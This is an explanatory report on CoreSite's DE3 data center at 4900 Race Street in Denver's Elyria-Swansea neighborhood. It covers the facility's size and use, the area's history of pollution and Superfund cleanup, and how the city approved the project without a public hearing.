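# The CoreSite Data Center in Denver's Elyria-Swansea Neighborhood and the Opposition to It

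## What is the data center at 4900 Race Street?

DE3 is a data center in Elyria-Swansea, a neighborhood in north Denver. CoreSite, a Denver company that rents out space for other organizations' computers, built it at 4900 Race Street, across from Elyria Park. The GES Coalition, a residents' organization and community land trust for Globeville, Elyria and Swansea, leads the opposition. Residents object to the data center's diesel generators, its demand for water and electricity, and a zoning rule that let city staff approve the project without a public hearing.

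A large crowd attended a community meeting about the dispute in February 2026. CoreSite declined to attend, citing safety. City officials said at the time that DE3 was the only data center in Denver that had a permit and was under construction, according to The Denver Gazette's *Denver's Elyria-Swansea residents fight new data center* (2026). In May the city council voted for a one-year pause on new data centers, which does not stop DE3. By October, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or a ban on data centers, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026), which ran with a picture of the CoreSite building in Denver.

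### The building and its neighbors

DE3 has three floors and about 170,000 square feet, roughly the area of three American football fields. It is the first of three buildings that CoreSite planned for a 15-acre lot. CoreSite's *Community Questions*, a question-and-answer sheet for residents, says that the company does not expect to build the other two, DE4 and DE5, before 2030, and that whether it builds them at all will depend on customer demand.

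When the reporter Sam Brasch visited during construction for Nevada Public Radio's *How the demand for power and data centers impact the American West*, tenants of Vina Apartments, an affordable housing project across the street, could see the building site. Tepeyac Community Health Center, a clinic for low-income patients, is a block away. Its medical director, Pam Valenza, told him she thought she had learned what the building was from a social media post. Brasch described the neighborhood as largely Spanish-speaking, with highways, an oil and gas refinery and a dog food factory around it.

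A senior housing project is also going in nearby. When asked why it would build so close to senior housing, CoreSite says it did not know about the project at first because Denver issued the data center's permit a year before it permitted the housing. That may well be right, but it does not address Vina's tenants, who were already living across the street while the data center went up.

A concrete plant operated on the lot before CoreSite arrived. CoreSite says on its community page that it spent nearly five months and almost $743,000 removing 2,454 cubic yards of landfill containing asbestos. The land is zoned for industrial use, so the argument about what the data center adds also raises the question of what else might have been built there.

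Published figures for the size of the building vary, almost entirely because CoreSite's own figures do. The company gives about 170,000 square feet on its community page, its DE3 product page and its sales sheet, *Denver DE3*, but 180,000 in an October 2025 press release (CoreSite, 2025). Local reporters have used one number or the other. CoreSite has consistently given the computing capacity as 18 megawatts, and there is no sign that the building grew, so the gap looks like loose rounding or a different way of measuring. For the whole campus, the sales sheet gives 590,000 square feet and the press release gives "approximately 600,000."

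A third number, 97,000 square feet, probably measures only the floor available for customers' computers. CoreSite used it for DE3 in an April 2025 announcement without saying what it covered. It also appears on CoreSite's web page *Denver Data Centers*, which lists the company's downtown sites at 32,000 and 5,100 square feet. Those two figures seem to count only the space for customers' computers. If the 97,000 does too, a little over half of DE3 would hold computers, and corridors, offices and electrical and cooling equipment would fill the rest. An industry directory, Baxtel's *CoreSite*, gives about 322,000 square feet of "data center space" for the whole campus, which is also a little over half of the total.

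### What a colocation data center does

A data center is a building full of servers, which are computers that store data or run calculations for people elsewhere. When someone in Denver pays a bill online or streams a film, the request travels by cable to a server, which sends back a response. Servers run day and night and turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a data center needs uninterrupted power and constant cooling.

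The utility Xcel Energy supplies DE3 with power at 13,200 volts, and equipment inside the building steps it down to 480 volts, according to CoreSite's sales sheet. If the grid fails, an uninterruptible power supply (usually batteries) immediately takes over until the diesel generators start. Water-cooled chillers and cooling towers remove the heat, and some of the water evaporates.

DE3 is a colocation, or multi-tenant, data center, where many customers install their own computers and pay CoreSite for space, power, cooling and network connections. A small customer might rent a single cabinet, while a larger one can rent a locked cage or a private suite, or have CoreSite fit out a section to order. The company compares the arrangement to a mall, where the shops share utilities and benefit from being near one another. For example, a streaming service can connect directly to a cable company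 in the same building.

That second advantage helps explain the location. CoreSite's first Denver data center, DE1, occupies part of the Denver Gas and Electric Building downtown, where the cables of many telecommunications networks meet. The company is linking DE3 to DE1 and DE2, over a distance of less than 3.5 miles, with dark fiber, which is optical cable that it can use for its own traffic. On its community page, CoreSite tells residents that distant data centers can make everyday applications slow. This is true over long distances, but it is a weak reason for choosing this lot. A signal in optical fiber covers about 120 miles in a thousandth of a second, so nobody sending a text message would notice if the servers were at the far edge of the metropolitan area. A short cable run to DE1 matters much more to customers who exchange large amounts of data between buildings, and it also reduces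 the cost of the cable.

A hyperscale data center is a much larger facility, and usually one big technology company fills it with its own equipment for cloud computing or AI. CoreSite says multi-tenant data centers are typically one-fifth the size. It gives no source for that ratio, and hyperscale sites vary widely in size, but DE3 is certainly small by comparison.

The industry compares data centers by power more often than by floor area, and usually measures that power in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. A megawatt measures the rate at which a building uses electricity, so a load of 18 MW running for one hour uses 18 megawatt-hours of energy. Denver7's *Data Center could use more power than DIA* puts Denver International Airport's power use at around 45 MW.

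CoreSite's figures of 18 MW for DE3 and 60 MW for the full campus are in "critical" megawatts, meaning power for the customers' computers alone. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses use additional power, so the building's full draw from the grid is higher than 18 MW.

### Owners and construction

CoreSite is a subsidiary of American Tower, a publicly traded company that owns or operates more than 224,000 communications sites worldwide, many of them cell towers. In July 2024 the investment firm Stonepeak (2024) announced a joint venture with CoreSite to develop and run DE3 at a cost of over $250 million. Stonepeak expected to hold 85% of the equity. CoreSite, the company residents have been negotiating with, would hold the other 15% and operate the building. Stonepeak had also bought a minority interest in CoreSite's wider data center business in 2022, so its economic stake in DE3 would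 be slightly more than 85%.

The trade press had covered the project well before that. Data Center Map's *CoreSite Denver (DE3)*, an entry in an industry directory, dates the campus announcement to December 2023. APMdigest's *CoreSite Announces Major Expansions in New York and Denver Data Center Campuses* reported that CoreSite had by then received conceptual approval for three buildings. Data Center Map dates the groundbreaking to June 2025. In early October, CoreSite announced that the frame had reached its full height and described DE3 as the first purpose-built colocation data center in Denver in two decades.

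The opening date has moved several times. CoreSite's Denver web page once gave the end of 2025, and the October 2025 release gave 2026. The question-and-answer sheet gave summer 2026 as the estimated completion date for the building, and the community page now gives "late 2026" for DE3 to be operational. The real delay is probably smaller than these dates suggest, because some refer to finishing the structure and others to serving customers, which comes later.

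CoreSite's *DE3 Construction Update* (2026) told neighbors on June 25, 2026, that the company would start up six backup generators in the coming days, first briefly and without load. A longer test under load would follow as one of the last steps in construction. The finished building is to have 14 generators. The joint venture planned to open it in three phases of 6 MW each, so starting with six generators would be consistent with opening at partial capacity. A month after the update, City Cast Denver's *The Data Center Being Built in Elyria-Swansea is Getting Loud* (2026) described the building as nearly complete.

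The data center had probably not opened as of early December 2026, though the evidence is thin. CoreSite's community page still puts the opening in the future. Baxtel lists DE3 as fully operational, but the same entry describes the building as "targeted for availability in 2026", which suggests that someone changed the status label without updating the rest. CoreSite is the better authority because it operates the building, though companies can be slow to update their web pages.

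### Is it an AI data center?

CoreSite tells residents that the building is not an AI data center. In the question-and-answer sheet, it contrasts its own buildings with "the hyperscale – or AI – data centers" in the news, which house a single company and often train AI models. In the June generator notice, CoreSite wrote that its data centers power everyday life "and not AI training models".

"Hyperscale" describes the size of a building and, usually, who occupies it. The first answer wrongly equates it with "AI," which describes what the computers inside are doing. A building with forty tenants can have AI hardware in any of its suites.

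The kind of AI work also affects where developers put the chips. Training a large model means running thousands of specialized chips, often for weeks or months, to fit the model to enormous amounts of data. These chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers like to put them in one place, which can be far from any city. Inference means running a finished model to answer users' questions or requests. Developers can spread this work over many smaller sites, and placing those sites near users has some benefit.

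DE3 would be an odd choice for training the largest AI models, because their developers now use sites that draw hundreds of megawatts. But an AI chip and its share of the server use about one to two kilowatts, so 18 MW could in principle power 9,000 to 18,000 chips. That would be enough to train a substantial model if one customer rented the whole building, which is not how CoreSite says it will rent the space.

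CoreSite's own statements do suggest that the data center will be used for AI inference. When Brasch asked why the company had chosen the site, a spokesperson cited its industrial zoning and its closeness to future AI users in Denver, Nevada Public Radio reported. In the October 2025 press release, CoreSite said it was building DE3 partly for customers who need powerful, densely packed computers, and it listed AI first among the uses, ahead of cloud computing. Two years earlier, Brian Warren, the executive in charge of development, had linked the company's campus expansions in Denver and New York to a surge in demand from AI and similar applications, according to APMdigest.

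In July 2025, CoreSite announced SV9, an "AI-ready" building in Silicon Valley, and described the demand behind it in nearly the same words it used for DE3 three months later. CoreSite's Denver web page has carried a banner about a partnership with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to host that company's AI systems.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The Nvidia banner advertises the company as a whole and doesn't show what DE3 will hold. CoreSite also left the "AI-ready" label out of its Denver release, and in 2025 every data center company had a reason to mention AI to investors. The design is not strong evidence either, because CoreSite was putting up buildings of this size for ordinary business customers before the AI boom. REjournals' *CoreSite expands in Chicago with opening of CH2 Data Center* (2020) describes a CoreSite building of 169,000 square feet and 18 MW, almost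 exactly the size and power capacity of DE3, which opened more than two years before ChatGPT.

Most of the customers CoreSite expects in Denver are of that ordinary kind. It lists technology and telecommunications, education, government, e-commerce and healthcare, without naming any tenants. But many such organizations now run AI services themselves, and a cloud provider that rents a suite may run them for thousands of others. The question-and-answer sheet's everyday examples are a map that reroutes a driver around an accident and a streaming service that recommends a video. Companies commonly use machine learning for both.

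CoreSite is right that DE3 is not a hyperscale data center, and probably right that nobody will train a leading AI model there. But its flat "no" to the question about AI goes further than its own marketing supports. Some of the 18 MW will likely run AI services, and the share will depend on tenants CoreSite has not named.

Whether the building is labeled an AI data center may matter less to the people across the street than how heavily its computers are used. A megawatt of AI chips gives off the same heat as a megawatt of bank servers. CoreSite expects moderate power and water use because, in its experience, its data centers average around half of what they are designed for, as customers do not all reach their maximum at once. A tenant that kept a large block of AI chips busy around the clock would raise that average.

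## How polluted was the neighborhood before the data center?

Elyria-Swansea was already one of the most polluted parts of Colorado when CoreSite broke ground. Lead and arsenic had contaminated hundreds of residential yards in the area, two interstate highways cross it, and the state's only oil refinery is a mile or two from the Race Street site. According to a CoreSite filing with the state, the neighborhood ranks at or near the top in Colorado for particulate matter, fine airborne particles that include diesel soot. The evidence is much weaker for the popular claim that its ZIP code, 80216, is the most polluted in the United States.

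### How homes and industry came to share the ground

The first heavy industry here was smelting, which uses heat to extract metal from ore. Two smelters, Omaha & Grant and Argo, refined gold, silver, copper, lead and zinc from as early as the 1870s until the early 1900s, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Fourth Five-Year Review Report for Vasquez Boulevard and I-70 Superfund Site* (2024). Globeville is named after a third smelter, the Globe plant. Stockyards and meatpacking plants grew up along the South Platte River and the railroads, and workers settled within walking distance. Many of the first houses were built because the industry was there, so it is only partly true that people chose to move next to it.

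Later decisions by governments and lenders kept homes and industry together. In the 1930s a federal agency graded city districts by how risky it thought mortgages there would be, and it gave much of this area the lowest grade. This practice, now called redlining, made it harder to borrow money to buy or repair a house. Denver's zoning kept land near the tracks open to industry. *As states spend millions to woo data centers* (Oldham, 2026) reported that more than two-thirds of the land in Globeville and Elyria-Swansea is now industrial or commercial, compared with one-third in Denver as a whole.

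In the 1960s, the state built an elevated stretch of Interstate 70 through Elyria and Swansea. In a Sierra Club article (DeChristopher, 2018), a former resident named Hernandez, who grew up at 4642 York Street, a few blocks from the data center site, remembered the builders demolishing half the block. In 2018, the state returned to widen the highway. It demolished dozens more homes, replaced the viaduct with a trench, and built a park over part of the trench beside Swansea Elementary School.

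The city is rebuilding the old stock show grounds on the neighborhood's western side as the National Western Center, a large complex for events and agriculture. According to *Northeast Denver neighborhood is nation's most polluted* (Svaldi, 2017), home values in 80216 had risen 250% in five years by early 2017, and some residents feared that the redevelopment projects would push them out. That history helps explain why people were suspicious of another large project before they knew much about it.

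### Lead and arsenic in the soil

Officials learned of the smelters' waste almost by accident. In 1993 the mining company ASARCO settled with Colorado over contamination around its Globe smelter and agreed to test yards in Globeville. It found scattered patches of arsenic farther and farther from the plant. The state then tested yards across the river in Elyria and Swansea, found high levels of both arsenic and lead, and asked the EPA for immediate help.

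In July 1999, EPA added the area to the Superfund list, the national register of the worst contaminated sites, as the Vasquez Boulevard and I-70 site. The residential part of the site covers about 4.5 square miles and some 4,500 properties in five neighborhoods, and includes Elyria Park, across the street from CoreSite's DE3 data center. The metal contamination was mostly in the top two inches of soil, where children play and people grow vegetables. EPA thought lead paint and pesticides might have added to the contamination from the smelters.

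Crews replaced the top 12 inches of soil with clean fill in any yard that had more than 400 milligrams of lead or 70 milligrams of arsenic per kilogram of soil. EPA and ASARCO cleaned 814 properties this way between 1998 and 2015. EPA eventually sampled 99% of the residential properties and has put notices in the property records of 53 homes whose owners refused testing or cleanup. In 2019, EPA took the residential area off the Superfund list and declared the cleanup protective of health (EPA, 2019).

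That judgment stood for five years. The 400 limit was calculated to keep at least 95% of young children below 10 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood. Scientists have since found harm at lower levels, and in January 2024 EPA issued stricter guidance based on a target of 5 micrograms. That September, EPA decided it could no longer say whether the Denver cleanup was protective and gave itself until September 30, 2027, to find out.

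In its 2024 review, EPA counted 1,258 uncleaned properties with between 200 and 400 milligrams of lead per kilogram of soil, and another nine above 400. Together, they make up about 35% of the 3,618 uncleaned properties with lead results. EPA's inspection notes also mention a home day care in Globeville with about 250 milligrams per kilogram.

In October 2025, the Trump administration replaced the 2024 guidance. EPA now looks more closely at yards above 200 parts per million (mg/kg) and considers faster removal above 600. It kept the blood target of 5. A yard above 200 does not automatically qualify for cleanup, so 1,258 is the maximum number of additional yards in that range that might need it. Pueblo, another old Colorado smelter town, is a better guide to the level EPA may choose. EPA (2026) has proposed lowering the cleanup level there from 350 to 240. A similar level in Denver would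 probably mean digging up hundreds more yards, though EPA has not published how many of the 1,258 are above 240.

Cleanup of the smelter grounds is further behind. As of the 2024 review, EPA had not chosen a remedy for either the Omaha & Grant or the Argo site, both of which remain on the Superfund list. Contamination had also reached the groundwater there, according to EPA's *Superfund Site Profile*. The yard program did not cover industrial land such as CoreSite's lot. EPA had decided it did not need to test commercial properties in the residential area because it assumed results from around the Globe smelter would also apply to them.

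*The EPA declares more than 4,800 north Denver properties non-toxic* (Denverite, 2019) reported that residents worried future construction would dig up old chemicals. The worry is reasonable for any large excavation here, and CoreSite did find asbestos on its lot. But a running data center does not add lead or arsenic to anyone's yard. The soil matters to the DE3 dispute mainly because the same families may already have been exposed to contaminants in it when a new kind of exposure begins.

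### The refinery and the other sources

Suncor's refinery in Commerce City, just north of the neighborhood, processes more than 100,000 barrels of oil a day and has a long record of violations. Colorado reached a $9 million settlement with the company in 2020, after settling four other enforcement cases against it in the preceding years, according to KUNC's *Suncor oil refinery to pay $9 million in historic Colorado pollution settlement* (2020).

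In February 2024, Suncor agreed to a larger settlement of $10.5 million over hundreds of unpermitted releases of pollutants, including sulfur dioxide, carbon monoxide and hydrogen sulfide, between July 2019 and June 2021, according to CPR News' *Suncor Energy agrees to largest air pollution penalty in Colorado history* (2024). State regulators linked many of the releases to power failures at the plant, and $8 million of the settlement was for making its electricity supply more reliable. Suncor has until December 31, 2026, to finish that work.

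Five months after the settlement, EPA and the state issued a notice accusing Suncor of breaking rules on benzene, which causes cancer, and other hazardous pollutants, according to EPA's *Federal, state inspections indicate Suncor refinery violated air quality regulations* (2024). The notice began an enforcement process and was not a finding of guilt.

The environmental groups GreenLatinos, 350 Colorado and the Sierra Club sued over what they say are thousands of days of violations. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2025, but the Tenth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for the region, revived it in August 2026. The court noted that the refinery continued to emit air pollution despite federal consent decrees more than twenty years old. The Colorado Sun reported that the ruling lets the groups try to prove that Colorado's enforcement has been too weak. The ruling does not decide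 whether the violations happened.

In a statement carried by CBS News after the 2024 settlement, Suncor said that since January 2023 its monitors at the refinery's edge had detected none of the toxic gases they were required to track. This is some evidence against routine leaks of those gases, but it doesn't cover soot or sulfur dioxide, and the monitoring began after the releases that led to the penalty.

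The refinery's violations don't show how much of its pollution reaches Race Street. They record emissions that exceeded a legal limit at the plant, while exposure a mile or two away depends on the wind and how high the gases rise. They also leave out the pollution the refinery releases every day within its permit limits.

Traffic is a steadier and closer source of pollution. I-70 and I-25 carry heavy diesel trucks past homes and schools, and pollution from a highway is usually highest within a few hundred yards of the road. Residents also live with rail yards and the smells of the pet food factory. *A Giant Oil Refinery Wants to Hide Its Role*, an article by the environmental law group Earthjustice, reports that a visitor smelled manure from passing cattle cars, marijuana from grow warehouses and an overwhelming stench of diesel. Smell is a poor guide to toxicity, since many dangerous pollutants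 have little or no odor, but it affects whether people open their windows or use the park.

### What the pollution and health figures show

On February 24, 2026, CoreSite filed an environmental justice summary with Colorado's health department, describing the pollution and social conditions around DE3. Oldham reported that the neighborhood is more exposed to air toxics than 93% of the state's census tracts, and more exposed to particulate pollution than 100% of them. Air toxics are pollutants, such as benzene, that can cause cancer or other serious illness. A census tract is a statistical area, usually with a few thousand residents.

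Colorado has roughly 1,450 tracts, so the first figure means about a hundred rank worse for air toxics. The second figure must be rounded, because no tract can rank above itself. If CoreSite rounded to the nearest percent, at most about seven tracts could have worse particulate pollution.

These figures are rankings, so they show that the area is worse than nearly everywhere else in Colorado but not by how much, and they cannot show how it compares with Houston or Los Angeles. They probably come from EnviroScreen, the state's mapping tool, which estimates air toxics from emissions weighted by distance from the source rather than measuring them with a monitor in each tract. EnviroScreen also ranks diesel soot separately from fine particles in general, and Oldham's article does not make clear which of the two the 100% refers to. The distinction is relevant because the data center has 14 diesel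 generators.

Even so, CoreSite had no obvious reason to exaggerate the pollution around its site, and the rankings are unsurprising for a location beside two interstates and near a refinery. The air here is therefore probably among the worst in the state for particle pollution.

About half the residents of Globeville and Elyria-Swansea have low incomes, and a majority are people of color, according to Oldham. Colorado gives extra protections to any "disproportionately impacted community," a category meant for places with high pollution burdens or vulnerable populations. The state applies this category to census block groups, which are smaller than tracts, according to CU Denver's *Cleaning the Air*. A block group can qualify on income or ethnicity alone, so the label by itself is not evidence of polluted air.

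The health evidence is weaker. Oldham wrote that residents have higher rates of respiratory illness than the rest of the Denver area, and Earthjustice said around 2018 that their rates of asthma, cancer, heart disease, diabetes and obesity were among the highest in Colorado. Neither gave a rate, a year or a count of hospital visits. The claims are plausible, and Alfonso Espino of the GES Coalition says he and his younger brother have asthma. But poverty, smoking, housing conditions and access to a doctor also affect these illnesses, so a high asthma rate near a highway does not show how much of the asthma the highway caused.

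The most precise health figures are old and come from the Superfund cleanup. Between November 2004 and October 2006, the city tested 661 people at free clinics in the affected neighborhoods. Twenty, or 3%, had more than 10 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood. More would have been above today's target of 5. The participants were volunteers, who may have had more or less reason to worry than their neighbors.

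### Is 80216 the most polluted ZIP code in the country?

Many news stories and campaign materials have repeated a claim about the neighborhood's pollution that comes from ATTOM Data Solutions, a property data company that was studying how environmental hazards relate to house prices. Its *2016 Environmental Hazard Housing Risk Index* ranked the neighborhood's ZIP code, 80216, as the highest risk of 8,642 ZIP codes, with a score of 455. The ZIP code ranked first again the next year, with 497 out of a possible 1,000, according to the company's *Foreclosure Rates Lower in Highest-Risk Zip Codes* (2018).

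The score is the sum of four parts, each worth up to 250 points:

- **Air quality**, based on how many days had no significant traces of common pollutants
- **Superfund sites** on the national list
- **Brownfields**, which are properties where actual or suspected contamination complicates reuse
- **Polluters**, meaning facilities that have to report toxic chemicals to EPA

Air quality makes up only a quarter of the score. The other three parts are based on hazards recorded in the area but don't measure what residents breathe or swallow. An old smelter site can raise the score even if the yards around it are clean.

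The equal weighting is also arbitrary. ATTOM gave no health-based reason for weighting brownfields as heavily as air pollution, and different weights could put a different ZIP code first. The company ranked only ZIP codes with enough housing data, out of more than 40,000 in the United States. An industrial district with few homes could be far more polluted and still be left out.

Later accounts soon dropped the qualifications. Denver7's *Denver zip code named the most polluted in the country* described the four factors correctly, but its headline presented a housing risk score as a pollution ranking. Svaldi's article in The Denver Post had a similar headline. DeChristopher wrote that 80216 had ranked highest in three of the four categories, which is hard to reconcile with the scoring. If the top ZIP code in each category received the full 250 points, ranking first in three would have given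 80216 at least 750. Perhaps the original claim was that 80216 fell in the highest risk group for three categories.

The index shows that 80216 had an exceptional concentration of recorded hazards in 2016 and 2017 among thousands of ZIP codes with a sizable number of homes. As Svaldi pointed out, it scored worse than the ZIP code around Love Canal in New York, the site of one of the country's most notorious toxic waste disasters. But the data are now about ten years old, and they never showed that Elyria-Swansea had the worst air in the country. El Semanario (2026) made a much more defensible claim when it reported on the residents' proposal to CoreSite, calling 80216 "one of the most environmentally burdened" ZIP codes in the country.

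### Does a small new source matter more here?

Residents often argue that a neighborhood with this history should not have to accept even a small new source of pollution. Their argument is based on cumulative burden, which is the combined effect of every source on the same people, together with conditions such as poverty or illness that can make the effects worse. Regulators usually review each source separately, so they could approve a dozen new sources that each look minor, even though residents would breathe the combined pollution.

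The best-supported reason for concern is that some people are more vulnerable to pollution. If extra pollution raised the number of asthma attacks by 1%, a neighborhood with 1,000 attacks a year would have ten more, while one of the same size with 500 would have five. The same increase in pollution does more harm where more people are already sick. Doctors have good evidence that particles and ozone can trigger asthma attacks, and that children and older people are at greater risk. This matters more here because a clinic, a park and senior housing are close to the generators.

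It is much less clear that added pollution does more damage because the air is already dirty. Researchers have found harm from fine particles even at low concentrations, with no clear safe level. But the risk seems to rise roughly in a straight line, or more slowly at higher concentrations. On that evidence, the same increase in particles would do a given person about as much harm in a clean suburb as in Elyria-Swansea, and possibly slightly more.

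Hazards might also make one another's effects worse. Some studies have found that traffic pollution affects children's asthma more when they live with chronic stress, which would matter in a neighborhood like this one. But these results are less consistent than those for particles alone, and they don't give regulators a multiplier to apply to a generator permit.

There is also a fairness argument, because the same few neighborhoods have hosted smelters, packinghouses, highways and a refinery for the benefit of the whole region. Someone could accept that DE3 would add very little pollution and still think another neighborhood should host it.

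CoreSite's question-and-answer sheet likens data centers to large office buildings with less traffic than an average office, and says they produce far fewer fumes and odors than typical industrial uses. The comparison is fair in some respects, especially since a concrete plant used to operate on the lot, and such plants usually bring dust and heavy trucks. But DE3 has 14 large diesel generators, which an office building normally doesn't. Whether it pollutes the neighborhood more than the concrete plant did depends largely on how often the generators run and how clean their exhaust is.

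## How was it approved without a public hearing?

Denver's planning staff could approve DE3 themselves because the zoning code already allowed it on that land. The lot is zoned I-B, General Industrial. A planning department spokesperson said the data center was approved as "Wholesale Trade or Storage, General," according to The Denver Gazette's *Denver plans moratorium on new data centers* (2026). That category is a use by right in the district, so an owner whose plans meet the written standards may build without a hearing or vote by the planning board or city council.

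### From purchase to construction

CoreSite bought the land in December 2022 for $33.15 million, according to public records cited by Baxtel. By the end of 2023, the company had conceptual approval for three buildings, an early step that does not authorize construction.

The next step was the site development plan, which sets out how the owner will arrange buildings and other features on the property. CoreSite was still finalizing this plan in late 2024, according to Government Technology's *Denver Data Center Won't Pursue Tax Breaks Amid Concern*. The planning department later told Denver7 that the city had approved it in March, which must mean March 2025, because the building's frame was complete by October 2025.

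The site plan covers DE3, DE4 and DE5, but each building needs its own permit before construction. The city issued DE3's building permit between late 2024, when CoreSite said it still had to get one, and the summer of 2025, when work was under way. A separate state air permit followed in July 2025. A planning spokesperson said in Axios' *Why Denver's considering a data center moratorium* (2026) that the city had not permitted DE4 or DE5 as of early 2026. CoreSite can therefore correctly say that the city approved three buildings in the site plan, even though the city has permitted only one.

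The City of Denver's *Text Amendments* web page describes a proposed zoning change that would keep approved site plans from expiring because of market conditions. The change could help CoreSite, which may not build DE4 and DE5 for years, though both would still have to meet any data center rules the city adopts in the meantime.

At the community meeting in February 2026, the energy policy analyst Morey Wolfson said he hoped the city would admit it had made a mistake by "fast-tracking" the project, The Denver Gazette reported. More than two years passed between the land purchase and the approval of the site plan, so the approval doesn't seem to have been unusually quick.

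### Why a data center counted as storage

Denver's code had no rules specific to data centers, so staff used the existing storage category. The choice had some basis, because a data center, like a warehouse, is a large building with few workers and little traffic. But a warehouse doesn't normally need 14 diesel generators or hundreds of thousands of gallons of cooling water a day. Council member Kevin Flynn said the category "really doesn't speak to what this facility is," according to The Gazette's *Denver stops new data centers for 12 months* (2026).

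CoreSite drew a similar distinction when it asked the council for a tax rebate in August 2024. Its representative argued that data centers, unlike traditional warehouses, generate a lot of revenue with little effect on local infrastructure, according to Citizen Portal's *Data center debate ignites over community impact and incentives* (2024). That article is an AI-written summary of the meeting, so its wording may be inaccurate. If the summary is roughly right, CoreSite was telling the council that its project was unlike a warehouse while the city was reviewing it in the same category as one.

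Denver's zoning administrator can issue a written determination on a use that the code doesn't list, and opponents then have 15 days to appeal to the Board of Adjustment, according to the City of Denver's *Denver Zoning Code* page. They have 30 days to appeal an interpretation of an existing rule. The planning department's explanation of DE3 cited neither kind of decision. Staff may have just applied the storage category, which would have left neighbors with no separate ruling to read or challenge. If there was a ruling, the deadline to appeal had probably passed before most neighbors heard of the project.

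The City of Longmont's *Interpretation 2025 004* (2026) records a request to count data centers as light industry in one employment district in Longmont, north of Denver. It gives the applicant's definition of a data center and states the district's purpose. Such a document lets residents see the reasoning, though it doesn't give them a hearing.

Aurora, Illinois, also used an old category for data centers. It classified them as warehouses and later had to respond to complaints from their neighbors, according to the city's *New Data Center and Warehouse Regulations*. Rules specific to data centers were rare when Denver approved the site plan. Of the 42 local data center ordinances and ballot measures in the Federation of American Scientists' policy guide *Before Breaking Ground*, only nine passed before 2026. Still, Denver had more reason than most cities to notice that it lacked such rules.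 Axios counted 46 data centers there, five of them occupying entire buildings, and council members had spent more than an hour questioning this project in 2024.

### The large development review that did not happen

At the February meeting, Alfonso Espino of the GES Coalition asked why the planning department had not required a large development review, The Denver Gazette reported. The council created this process by a 13–0 vote in July 2019 (Bryson, 2019, *For the first time since the '90s, Denver changes its official approach*). Planners said developers had tended to lead the old process, which often left communities feeling confused and ignored. The new process also lowered the size threshold from ten acres to five.

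Under the new process, staff consider whether a site needs the larger review whenever someone applies for a site development plan, according to the City of Denver's *Large Development Review and Infrastructure Master Plans*. A committee of department directors, including those for planning, public works and parks, decides. One criterion is whether the project covers more than five acres, and CoreSite's lot is nearly three times that size. The city's page also says that a development of more than five acres requires an infrastructure master plan, which coordinates things like drainage, streets and open space.

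The campus therefore looks like a clear candidate for review under the city's summary. The city does not appear to have explained publicly why the campus did not go through one. The directors may have thought the process was meant for land that several owners would develop, with new streets and parks between the buildings, whereas CoreSite owned the whole lot and had one plan for it. The full zoning code may also give the committee more discretion than the summary suggests. But the city says it designed the review for large sites built in phases, and CoreSite plans to build this campus in phases over about a decade.

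A review would have required CoreSite to hold a community meeting and explain its concept before filing a formal application. It would also have brought the project before a committee that includes Denver Water and the city's health and climate offices. These agencies could have asked for studies of the whole campus at the start.

The city's review process for large developments probably would not have let anyone reject the data center. Bryson wrote that the council would have to adopt a preliminary plan for each large development, but the city says that agencies agree on a written framework and does not mention a council vote. The framework coordinates studies, infrastructure and development requirements, and nothing in the city's description suggests that it can prohibit a use that the zoning allows.

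CoreSite's land already had the zoning it needed, so the project did not require a rezoning. The planning board and the city council both hold hearings on a rezoning, and because the council can refuse, the developer has a reason to offer something in return. In another Denver case, a council committee advanced a rezoning together with an agreement that made promises on affordable housing and historic preservation legally enforceable, according to an AI-written summary by Citizen Portal. The council had some leverage over CoreSite in 2024, when the company wanted a tax rebate, but lost it when CoreSite withdrew the request and went ahead without the rebate.

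### Which came first, the data center or the senior housing?

CoreSite's claim that its permit came a year before the senior housing's is hard to reconcile with the other dates. CoreSite had neither an approved site plan nor a building permit in late 2024. If its permit came in the spring of 2025, the claim would put the housing's permit in the spring of 2026, but Oldham described the senior building as already half-built in mid-April 2026.

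Perhaps CoreSite is counting from the conceptual approval in 2023, or the gap was shorter than a year. The company could still be right about the order of events. Its claim that it didn't know about the housing at first is also plausible, since it chose the land in 2022. But it could have learned of the housing project well before construction, because housing developers usually submit plans to the city months before they get a permit.

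Even if CoreSite is right about the order of the two projects, the city handled both. It allowed housing for older people a few yards from a lot where it had approved, or was reviewing, a building with a row of diesel generators. The order probably did not affect DE3's approval, since the Vina apartments across the street did not trigger a hearing.

### Who knew about the project in 2024?

City staff presented the project to a council committee in August 2024, and the committee twice postponed a vote on the rebate. The presentation described a three-building, 600,000-square-foot campus, according to 9News, which covered it at the time. State Senator Julie Gonzales, who represents the neighborhood, told a legislative hearing on March 18, 2026, that even local council members "had no idea what was taking place," Oldham reported, but that is not literally true. Council President Amanda Sandoval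 has since apologized for not stopping the data center when the rebate request came to the council.

Gonzales's claim is more plausible if she was referring to the project's details. Council members complained in August 2024 that they lacked information about its energy demand, according to Citizen Portal. The city approved the site plan about seven months later. Only the rebate required a council vote, so some members may well have missed the site plan's approval. Darrell Watson, who represents the area on the council, and two at-large members did not answer Oldham's questions about the approval.

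CoreSite says it held community meetings with Watson in June and October 2024. Citizen Portal's *Data center project set to transform Denver economy* (2024), another AI-written summary of the August meeting, provides some independent support for the first. It mentions a June session for residents and says the law did not require one. CoreSite is the only source for the October meeting. Watson told Denver7 in August 2026 that residents' "first burning concern" was how this could have happened. If CoreSite's account is right, he had helped host two meetings about the project before the city approved the site plan.

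It is unclear how well the meetings informed the neighborhood, because CoreSite has not said how many people came, how it invited them or whether it provided Spanish interpretation. Even the medical director of the clinic a block away thought she had learned about the data center from social media. The address may have added to the confusion, because the 2024 coverage placed the campus at 5050 Race Street, while the city and CoreSite now use 4900 Race Street for DE3.

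In its question-and-answer sheet, CoreSite explains its timing by saying it had to follow the city's planning steps before it could share features such as the building layout. This is hard to reconcile with its claim to have consulted residents early. Either the layout wasn't ready to share and people at the first meeting had little to respond to, or it was ready and they could comment, but no official had to consider their comments.

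Residents also accuse the city of failing to notify them adequately. Watson says the code required no community meetings, and coverage of the dispute identifies no legally required notice that the city failed to give. On that evidence, the city followed its rules, and the residents' complaint is about how little notice those rules require.

### Should a project like this need a hearing?

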